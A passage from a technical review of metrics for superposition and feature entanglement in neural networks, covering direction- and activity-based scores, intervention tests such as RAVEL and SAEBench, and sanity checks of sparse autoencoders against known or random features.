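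Some mixing arises whatever the seed, because the SAE is allowed too few active latents. In a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and allowed it 1.8 active latents per input. Training moved it away from the correct directions. They also proved that with too few active latents, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Separate runs could therefore converge on the same wrong directions, so agreement between seeds does not show that the latents are correct.

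Incidental polysemanticity shows a similar pattern in the network itself. Training with a new random seed changes which features share a neuron, but the expected number of shared neurons stays at about n²/(4m).

### Objections to the view

These faults in the estimator do not show that a language model lacks superposition. The main toy experiments used fewer features than dimensions and placed the features at right angles. They show that mixed latents can appear without overlapping features, but not that a language model's features are arranged this way. Chanin and his co-authors accept that language models use superposition. When a model has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap, however badly an SAE estimates the overlap.

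A merged latent may also be a correct description of the network. In the absorption example, the activation is w₁ for most words starting with S and w₁ + w₂ for "short". One can describe this either as two orthogonal features, w₁ and w₂, that are sometimes active together, or as two overlapping features, w₁ and w₁ + w₂, that are never active together. Both descriptions fit every activation exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

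Networks can also merge features themselves, because a layer with limited width has to compress its features, much as a narrow SAE does. In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions. An SAE that showed overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in such a network would accurately reflect how the network represents them.

Interventions can help choose between descriptions when activations alone cannot. If later layers use the same direction to read the first letter of "short" as they do for other S words, the description with two orthogonal features is more useful. The experiment with latent 1085 supports this for one word in one model. Showing that estimation errors account for most of the measured entanglement would require similar tests on many kinds of feature.

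An easier check is to keep the language model fixed and vary the SAE's width, sparsity and seed, so that any change in the entanglement score comes from the estimation. If the score changes a lot, it is weak evidence about why the model makes mistakes. Even if it stays the same, it could contain an error that every SAE shares, which researchers can rule out only by testing the method on features they already know.

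## Metrics based on feature directions and feature activity

Researchers can score the entanglement of an estimated set of features without changing the network. Some metrics use only the features' directions, and others use only their activity. The interference in a feature's reading depends on both, because each other active feature adds its value multiplied by its overlap with the feature being read.

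The direction-based metrics are easy to compare on a regular pentagon of five feature directions, each of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. The 2022 toy model learned roughly this arrangement for five sparse features in two dimensions.

### Pairwise overlap and coherence

The simplest metric is the cosine similarity of two feature directions. For n features, an n × n table holds the values for all pairs. In the pentagon, each row of this table contains a 1 for the feature itself, two entries of 0.31 for the neighbouring directions, and two of −0.81 for the directions 144 degrees away.

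Researchers usually reduce the table to an average, and the result depends heavily on which average they use. Over all pairs of different features in the pentagon, the mean cosine similarity is −0.25, the mean absolute value is 0.56 and the mean square is 0.375. The squares add up to 7.5 over the 20 ordered pairs, which is the lowest possible total, n(n − m)/m, for n = 5 directions in m = 2 dimensions.

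An average can also hide one harmful pair. Suppose 100 features in 100 dimensions are all at right angles, except for two that have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The mean squared overlap is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for random directions in the same space. By this measure the features look almost perfectly separate, but a tied readout of either feature in the pair would pick up 95% of the other.

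Coherence, the largest overlap between any two features, would reveal this pair:

μ = max |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all i ≠ j

The pentagon's coherence is 0.81. The Welch bound for five directions in a plane is 0.61, but no arrangement reaches it. Five lines through a point divide 180 degrees into five angles, so at least one angle is 36 degrees or less, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81.

Unlike an average, the coherence μ guarantees a limit on interference. If the directions have length 1 and at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the interference in a tied reading is at most kμ. For example, with a coherence of 0.05 and ten active features, a tied reading is wrong by at most 0.5.

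The guarantee is often far too pessimistic, since it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all shift the reading the same way. Coherence also depends only on the pair of directions that overlaps most, so an SAE that has learned the same feature twice has a coherence close to 1 however well separated its other directions are.

### Feature capacity

Feature capacity gives each feature its own score. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as the squared self-overlap divided by the total squared overlap:

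Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity "dimensionality".

In the pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5. Its capacity is therefore 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five capacities add up to 2. The sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so we can think of a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself.

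If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity equals the squared correlation between its value and its tied linear reading. In the pentagon, the feature itself contributes 1 unit of variance to the reading and the other four together contribute 1.5, so the squared correlation is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

Elhage and colleagues computed the capacities of 400 equally important features in toy models with 30 dimensions. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Some features combined these shapes at right angles to each other. For example, a triangle and an opposite pair fit five features into three dimensions, with capacities adding up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

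In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues studied, capacity determines exactly how much harm the interference does. A network with too few neurons has to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values, and each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the part of the average loss that comes from interference is

2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over i ≠ j = 2 Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1)

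For the pentagon, both sides equal 15. The right-hand side contains only each feature's length and capacity, with no pairwise overlaps, so it can be used to work out how the network should divide its dimensions. At the optimum, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount.

For five equally important features, two dimensions and a kurtosis of 9, their formulas give each feature a capacity of 0.4. Making one feature twice as important as the others raises its capacity to 0.89, and at about 2.3 times their importance it gets a whole dimension. If its importance falls below 0.4 times that of the others, the network should drop it.

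In other models, features with the same capacity can have very different errors. Capacity uses squared overlaps, so two features each have a capacity of 1/2 whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. A ReLU decoder can recover rare features from opposite directions almost perfectly, but no decoder can tell apart two features that share one direction.

### Features per dimension

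A simpler metric uses only the lengths of the feature directions:

features per dimension = (‖w₁‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²) / m

Elhage and colleagues introduced dimensions per feature, which is the number of hidden dimensions divided by the sum of the features' squared lengths. In their toy model, a represented feature usually has a squared length near 1 and a dropped one has a length near 0, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. As they made the features sparser, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 over a wide range of sparsity, and then near 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the model arranged features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

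This formula gives 5/2 = 2.5 features per dimension for the pentagon only if its directions have length 1. A trained network can lengthen them to make up for a negative bias. To recover any single yes-or-no feature exactly, the pentagon needs a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. The formula then gives 3.6 features per dimension, although the pentagon still has five features in two dimensions.

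The formula can also give a number that is too low. In the bag-of-words experiments, projecting 10,000 words onto 800 dimensions gave a total squared length of 800, or one feature per dimension. This is the same result as if only 800 words were represented, all at right angles to each other, even though thousands of words had overlapping directions.

The table compares four arrangements of directions of length 1 in a plane.

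| Arrangement | Coherence | Capacity of each feature | Sum of capacities | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.81 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Two opposite pairs at right angles | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Four directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Five copies of one direction | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |

By coherence, the opposite pairs are more entangled than the four directions between 0 and 135 degrees, but a ReLU decoder works better on them. When one feature in the opposite pairs is active, the decoder reads all four features correctly without a bias. In the other arrangement, an active feature causes a false reading of 0.71 on at least one other feature. None of the four metrics reflects this difference correctly, because none accounts for the decoder.

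### Packing degree

Shi and colleagues propose a metric that includes the decoder. The packing degree is the number of features per dimension that are in superposition and recoverable:

κ = (1/m) × the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions for superposition

The conditions given earlier are that every feature in the set must overlap with another, and that one decoder of the chosen type must recover them all within the chosen tolerance. Computing κ therefore requires the feature directions, the distribution of the feature values, a type of decoder and a tolerance.

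If each of the five features in the pentagon with lengthened directions is independently present on 2% of inputs, the ReLU decoder recovers each feature with an R² of about 0.95. With a tolerance that requires an R² of at least 0.9, all five features count and the packing degree is 5/2 = 2.5. The best linear decoder reaches an R² of 0.4, so no feature counts and the packing degree is 0.

Because the metric has a cutoff, a small change in the data can change it a lot. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs instead, the same ReLU decoder has an R² of about 0.87 and misses the tolerance for all five features. The overlap condition also means that a network that stores every feature at right angles to the others has a packing degree of 0, even if all of them are perfectly recoverable.

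Shi and colleagues also define the superposition benefit, which measures whether overlap helps. It is the lowest reconstruction error possible without overlap at the same width, minus the lowest error possible with the actual arrangement. For two features in opposite directions on one dimension, each present on 5% of inputs, these errors are 0.0475 and 0.0050 with the best possible decoders. The benefit is therefore 0.0425, so this arrangement allows lower error than any without overlap, even though its coherence is 1.

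Nobody appears to have reported a packing degree for a trained language model. Shi and colleagues, who introduced the metric in September 2026, calculated it only for the example with two features in one dimension. To calculate it for a language model, researchers would need to know the true values of the model's features on many inputs. They could use human-labelled properties as the features, but a layer with thousands of dimensions would need thousands of recoverable labelled features to reach a packing degree of even 1.

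### Overlap between named groups of features

Often the question is narrower than how entangled a whole layer is. Someone who wants to change how a model handles harmful requests may only need to know whether the relevant features overlap with those for the language of the conversation. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, published in August 2026, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The measurement had four steps:

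1. The researchers asked each model potentially harmful questions in eight languages. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was harmful.
2. At every layer, they used an SAE to find how active each latent was at the last token of the question.
3. For each language and layer, they selected the five latents whose activity best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five most specific to that language.
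4. They compared these groups using Jaccard overlap and mean nearest-neighbour cosine similarity.

Jaccard overlap is the number of latents in both groups divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two groups of five that share one latent have a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. The metric needs only the lists of latents.

The nearest-neighbour metric uses directions. For each latent in group A, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any latent in group B, then averages these values over group A. Suppose each group has two latents. The first latent in A has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 with the two in B, and the second has 0.1 and 0. The score from A to B is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. From B to A it is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, so the result depends on which group comes first.

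In the last third of the layers, the scores between harm latents and language latents differed considerably between models:

| Model | Latents per SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,688 | 0.34 on average |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32,768 | 0.30 on average |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 16,384 | 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the language |

In these layers, Gemma had a Jaccard overlap of 0 for six of the eight languages, although the cosine similarities were above 0. The highest cosine similarity was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen, where the Jaccard overlap was only 0.09. A shared latent has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, but with so little overlap, shared latents can account for only about 0.16 of the 0.57. The rest came from different latents with similar directions.

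The researchers also compared safety latents across languages. In Qwen's late layers, the latents for harmless answers in Indonesian and Vietnamese had a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 and a cosine similarity of 0.75. In all three models, English had the least in common with the other languages. Its cosine similarities with them in the late layers were at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen.

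Part of the difference between models could come from the SAEs. The model with the widest SAEs had the highest score, and the model with the narrowest had the lowest. Feature splitting in the wider SAEs could raise the nearest-neighbour score even if the models themselves did not differ. SAE width is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the three models had similar scores in the first third of the layers. A fairer comparison would use SAEs of the same type and relative width.

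Low scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because the highest of several cosine similarities is usually positive even for random directions. For groups of five random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.02. The harm latents for English and Hindi scored about the same, 0.021, at one late layer in Llama. Gemma's late-layer scores are several times higher than expected for random directions, but SAE directions are not random, and unrelated latents may share a component. The study compared each score with the same model's average over its layers, which shows where in the model the score is high. It would also need a comparison with randomly chosen groups of latents to show that the overlap is specific to safety and language.

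### The effective feature count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the activity of SAE latents and ignore their directions. To get the effective feature count F:

1. Add up each latent's activity over many inputs.
2. Divide by the total activity of all latents to get the latent's share, pᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly.
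4. Take the exponential, F = exp(H).

F is 1 if all the activity belongs to one latent, and D if D latents are equally active. Rarely active latents add little to F, so it doesn't require a threshold for which ones to count. Dividing F by the number of neurons (or dimensions) in the layer gives the paper's measure of superposition.

Suppose that three latents on two neurons have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is

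H = ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 4 = 1.04

F is then exp(1.04) = 2.83, and the ratio is 2.83/2 = 1.41. By this measure, the layer stores about 1.4 effective features per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, by analogy with the limits of data compression. However, F can be lower than that number. For example, four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective count of 2.6, but storing them at right angles takes four neurons. A ratio below 1 therefore does not rule out interference.

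### How well the count works

To test the count, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the 2022 design, each with 20 features and five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. They computed reference values from the toy models' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations and computed F from the SAEs. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. The squared-length formula for features per dimension worked about as well as the entropy formula on the toy models' weights, but it failed on the SAEs' weights, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the reference values were between 1 and 4.

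The correlation shows that the count can rank toy models by how many features they pack into their neurons, but not that the absolute numbers are right, because multiplying every count by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. The test also did not compare the count with the errors that interference causes.

The researchers ran a second test to see whether the count depends on the size of the SAE. They used networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained to compute whether the number of ones among four selected input bits is odd or even, and varied the SAE from half as many latents as neurons to 16 times as many. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the count levelled off as the SAE grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed most features. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE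 settings instead of treating F as a literal number of features.

### What the count has found

Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons so that a network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. It can make neurons more polysemantic by spreading each feature over several neurons. But on the odd-or-even task, it lowered the effective feature count by up to 50%, with the largest drops in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that storing each feature redundantly reduces the number of features a network can represent. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have lost features they needed.

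The count also changed during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. In a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 on 40% of the possible pairs, the effective feature count dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. The count also correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of a model's complexity. The experiment used a single random seed, and the researchers describe all these applications as exploratory.

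For tasks with known algorithms, they studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some had weights compiled from a program, and others learned the task by training. Both kinds had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled network for reversal had 45 dimensions, so its ratio of features to dimensions was about 0.3. As the researchers compressed the networks into fewer dimensions, the ratio rose to about 1. With further compression, the networks lost features and eventually failed at the task, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, and superposition works well only for sparse features.

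The only language model in the study was Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. The researchers used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents and about 20,000 text samples. The number of effective features was highest in the MLP outputs, lower in the residual stream and lowest in the attention outputs. Across the layers, it rose early, fell in the middle, rose again and fell before the end. For the MLP with the highest count, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features (about 11 per dimension) out of 21,000 active latents, but a figure caption gives 10,000 (about 20 per dimension).

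Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, raised the count in some networks and lowered it in others.

### How the two kinds of metric can disagree

Splitting a latent raises the effective feature count even though the network hasn't changed. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two equally active features at right angles. An SAE with one latent per feature gives F = 2 and a ratio of 1. If a wider SAE splits one feature into two latents with the same direction, each active half as often, the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as in the earlier example. F then rises to 2.83 and the ratio to 1.41, so the layer appears to be in superposition although its two features do not overlap.

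The same split affects direction-based metrics in different ways. The coherence rises from 0 to 1, because two latents now have the same direction. The capacities still sum to 2, because the two new latents have a capacity of 1/2 each. If an activity-based score rises while the total capacity stays the same, splitting is a likely explanation.

Absorption can raise both kinds of score. In the earlier example with "starts with S" and "short", the two features were at right angles, but full absorption raised the cosine similarity between their latents from 0 to 0.71. It also raised the effective feature count from 1.82 to 1.96, because the general latent lost some of its activity, which made the latents' shares of activity more equal. High scores on both kinds of metric therefore don't prove that the network's features are entangled.

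The opposite disagreement occurs when feature directions move closer together but activity doesn't change. Two equally active features on two neurons have an effective count of 2 and a ratio of 1, whatever the angle between them. But if that angle is 10 degrees, their cosine similarity is 0.98, and even a little noise would make them hard to read separately.

Direction-based metrics can in turn give too much weight to features that are rarely active. If feature j has a value of 1 when it is active, the mean squared interference it adds to feature i's tied reading is the squared overlap multiplied by the probability that j is active. A feature with an overlap of 0.9 that occurs on one input in 10,000 adds 0.00008. A feature with an overlap of 0.1 that occurs on one input in ten adds 0.001, about 12 times as much. The common feature adds more interference on average, but the rare one is more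 likely to cause an error on the inputs where it appears. Analyzing ordinary mistakes therefore requires knowing which features a task combines. Compositional interference is based on this idea and scores how closely the directions of those features overlap.

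## Metrics based on interventions, and tests against known features

Researchers can test entanglement directly by changing one feature and measuring what else changes. For n features, the results fill an n × n table, where the entry in row i and column j is the change in feature j after an intervention on feature i. If no features are entangled, only the diagonal entries differ from zero.

The result of an intervention test depends on how researchers change the feature and measure the effects. They can copy the feature's value from another input, set latents to zero, or push the activation along a direction. They can then look for effects in the model's answers or in probe readings.

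### Swapping one attribute

*RAVEL* contains facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test a candidate feature for a city's continent, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt about Tokyo and record the value of the candidate feature.
2. Give it "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value for Paris with the value for Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
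3. Make the same replacement in prompts about other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".
4. Repeat this for many pairs of cities and compute the score.

The score is the average of two proportions:

score = (Cause + Iso)/2

The Cause score measures how often the answer about the target attribute changes to the other city's value. The Iso score measures how often answers about the other attributes stay the same.

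A score of 1 means the intervention always changes the target attribute and nothing else. But an intervention with no effect has a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores about 0.5. In Llama 2 7B, replacing the whole activation scored about 0.4. An SAE scored 0.47 to 0.49, which is no better than not intervening. The best method, which trained on both goals at once to find a subspace, scored 0.60 on new entities and 0.66 on new prompts.

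No method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable. Country and language could be inseparable in these tests even if their directions don't overlap. If the model works out a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language. Intervention scores therefore reflect both overlap and how later layers use a feature.

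### Removing latents

*SAEBench* adapts this test to SAEs by training a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It also introduces two tests that set latents to zero. These are stricter in one respect, because zeroing removes a concept only if it covers every latent that represents the concept, while changing a few of those latents can be enough to alter an answer.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether a few latents contain an unwanted attribute:

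1. Train a probe to recognise a profession from biographies in which profession and gender always go together, such as those of male doctors and female nurses. The probe may learn to rely on gender.
2. Find the N latents whose average activity differs most between biographies of men and of women.
3. Set these latents to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Test the probe on biographies in which profession and gender are unrelated.

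The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

For example, if removing the latents raises the accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained on unbiased data reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. A high score should mean that the removed latents held most of the information about gender and little about profession.

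Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether related classes have separate latents:

1. Train one probe for each of four professions.
2. Find the N latents whose removal most harms the probe for one of them, such as "nurse".
3. Set these latents to zero and measure the drop in every probe's accuracy.
4. Subtract the average drop for the other three professions from the drop for "nurse", then repeat for each profession and average the results.

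If the accuracy for "nurse" falls by 30 percentage points and the accuracy for each other profession falls by 2, the result for "nurse" is 0.28. A high score should mean that each profession has its own small group of latents. Neither SCR nor TPP runs the rest of the language model, so they measure effects on probes rather than on the model's behaviour.

*SAEBench* compared more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on five of them, although several other designs reconstructed activations better. For most designs, raising the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction but lowered the SCR score. The researchers suspect that feature splitting caused the drop.

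### Testing several concepts together

The side effects that Mueller and colleagues found when steering apparently well-separated latents came from a larger comparison of methods. For their dataset, they used a grammar with a probability for each rule to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four labels:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
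- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

To correlate two labels, the researchers trained the probes and SAEs on extra sentences that had both. They did not change the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so the correlation could affect only how the probes and SAEs identified concepts.

The study compared linear probes with four kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, SpADE and SSAE. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. An SSAE is trained on the differences between the activations of paired sentences. The baselines were an untrained SAE, the model's own neurons, and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

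One score, the mean correlation coefficient, finds the latent that correlates best with each concept and averages these correlations. Probes scored highest until the correlation between the concepts reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAEs and TopK SAEs generally scored best. A second set of scores measures how many concepts each latent predicts and how many latents it takes to predict each concept. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten latents.

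Since most latents predicted only one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. For each label, they set the latent that correlated best with it to five times its maximum activation. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every label changed. The selectivity of a latent is

selectivity = |change in its own label| / Σ |change in each label of the other concepts|

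The table gives the average selectivity when the correlation in the training data was 0.1.

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The sum covers seven to nine labels, depending on the concept, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that unrelated labels changed, on average, by roughly half as much as the intended one. Raising the correlation to 0.9 produced a similar pattern of side effects, so correlated training data probably did not cause them.

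Testing one concept at a time would have hidden much of this, because steering usually raised the log-odds of the intended label and would have looked successful on that measure alone. Selectivity also depends on the concept. For SSAEs on Gemma, the most selective latent scored 0.80, more than twice the average.

Correlational scores also ignore the SAE's decoder. They depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, but steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent was active on the same inputs but had another latent's decoder direction. The SAE's accuracy on a probing test barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, but its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A latent can therefore detect a concept very accurately and still have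 the wrong decoder direction for changing it.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once, and the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). The side effects therefore came from each latent individually, not from an interaction between them. Overlapping directions would produce this pattern, because interference adds linearly, but so would a later layer that computes one concept from another in a roughly linear way.

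The study tested only four concepts, on generated sentences and two fairly small models. It also steered each latent at five times its maximum activation, which is far outside the normal range, so weaker steering might be more selective.

### Recovering features that researchers chose

None of these tests establishes that a latent matches one of the network's features, because nobody has a full list of a language model's features. Researchers can check for a match on artificial activations, which they build from directions they choose.

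Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, so an average input had 20 active features. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and about 20 active latents per input, to match the number of features and the average number active. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

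A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. But a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they limit the number of active latents, so a small change in the method can determine whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

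This case is difficult because random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.1, so 20 other active features, each with a value of 1, add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to a tied reading. The TopK result shows that the activations still contained enough information to find the directions.

The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An entanglement score computed from such an SAE would provide little information about rare features, even though interference involving them may be the most likely to cause errors.

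Board games provide known properties to test for in a network that has learned its own features. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on the moves of chess games. The position of every piece follows from the moves, so the researchers could label each activation with the state of the board. Their coverage score measures how well single latents detect each property, and their board reconstruction score measures how well all the highly precise latents together recover the board.

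| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The probes could read the information linearly from the activations, so the low coverage does not mean the network failed to represent the board. The higher reconstruction score suggests many properties were spread over several latents, as in the sentences of Mueller and colleagues. But the properties people use to describe a board may not be the network's own features. If the network had separate features for a protected and an unprotected knight on the same square, an SAE that found both would still lose coverage for "knight on this square".

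The chess study also shows that a score can be high because part of the board is easy to guess. At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares.

### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good scores on a real language model require learned directions. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. A frozen decoder kept its starting directions. A soft-frozen decoder could change them, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A third control froze the encoder instead.

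The controls scored about as well as fully trained SAEs. On automated interpretability, where a language model predicts from a written description when a latent will be active, the controls scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. On RAVEL, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

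The RAVEL result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees from its random starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random directions start out nearly at right angles to any given feature, so turning 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance that any latent could match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a partial match may be enough to change the model's answer.

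They also tried tighter limits, which make it possible to test this explanation. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with the highest cosine similarity a direction could reach with a feature initially at right angles to it.

| Decoder | Highest possible similarity to the feature | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
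| Soft-frozen, limit 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen, limit 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen, limit 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The RAVEL score falls as the directions become less free to move, and completely random directions score only slightly above the 0.5 expected from doing nothing. Learned directions therefore matter for RAVEL at this layer, although they don't have to be accurate. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls 0.48 to 0.52, so RAVEL could hardly have revealed a difference.

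A more demanding test clearly separates trained from random directions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. They tested whether editing a small, fixed number of latents could match the effect of replacing the activation with one from a prompt with different names. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse on this test than trained ones. The limit on the number of edits may explain the difference from RAVEL, since many poorly aligned directions can together produce a change that a few of them cannot.

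Other researchers have started to use the frozen decoder as a control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes it in a test of whether matching latents from different training runs have the same effect.

### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin, a co-author of *SAEBench*, audited six of its evaluations in May 2026. To measure their noise, he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was lowest for RAVEL, at 0.2% of the average score, and highest for TPP, at 23% with 50 latents removed and 39% with ten.

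With ten latents removed, TPP had an average score of 0.025. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.039 before the difference was reliable, which is more than the average score. SCR was less noisy, but single runs still had to differ by 0.031, compared with an average score of 0.174.

To check what the scores measure, Chanin used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He also built an oracle, an SAE with the exact directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. The oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the test involved only features that the oracle contained. A higher SCR score therefore doesn't always mean that an SAE separates features better.

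The table combines three of the audit's checks. The correlation compares the ranking of the 35 SAEs by each score with their ranking by how well they match the true directions.

| Score | Noise between runs | Correlation with true match | Effect of shuffling the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 0.49 to 0.76 | None |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Not tested | None |
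| RAVEL | 0.2% | Not tested | Falls from 0.70 to 0.29 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.65 | Falls from 0.21 to 0 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 6.2% | −0.64 | Not tested |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 39% | −0.03 | Falls from 0.05 to 0 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 2.8% | 0.60 | Not tested |

The correlation of 0.65 for SCR is fragile. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on variants of the artificial data with different feature frequencies or strengths. SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B when ten latents were removed, and TPP fell for all four when 50 or more were removed. If these scores measured quality, the declines would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

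RAVEL's low noise comes partly from averaging. Its Cause and Iso scores each varied by about 2.5–2.8% between runs, but their average varied by only 0.2%, so one must have risen when the other fell. This would happen if some runs copied more latents than others, which changes more of the target answers but also more of the others. Two SAEs with the same RAVEL score can therefore have quite different amounts of side effects, which only Iso measures.

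### Which scores remain useful

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and keeping reconstruction error, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the average RAVEL score. The most reliable of the feature tests was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. But sparse probing and automated interpretability do not depend on the decoder directions, so they cannot measure whether a feature can be changed separately from others.

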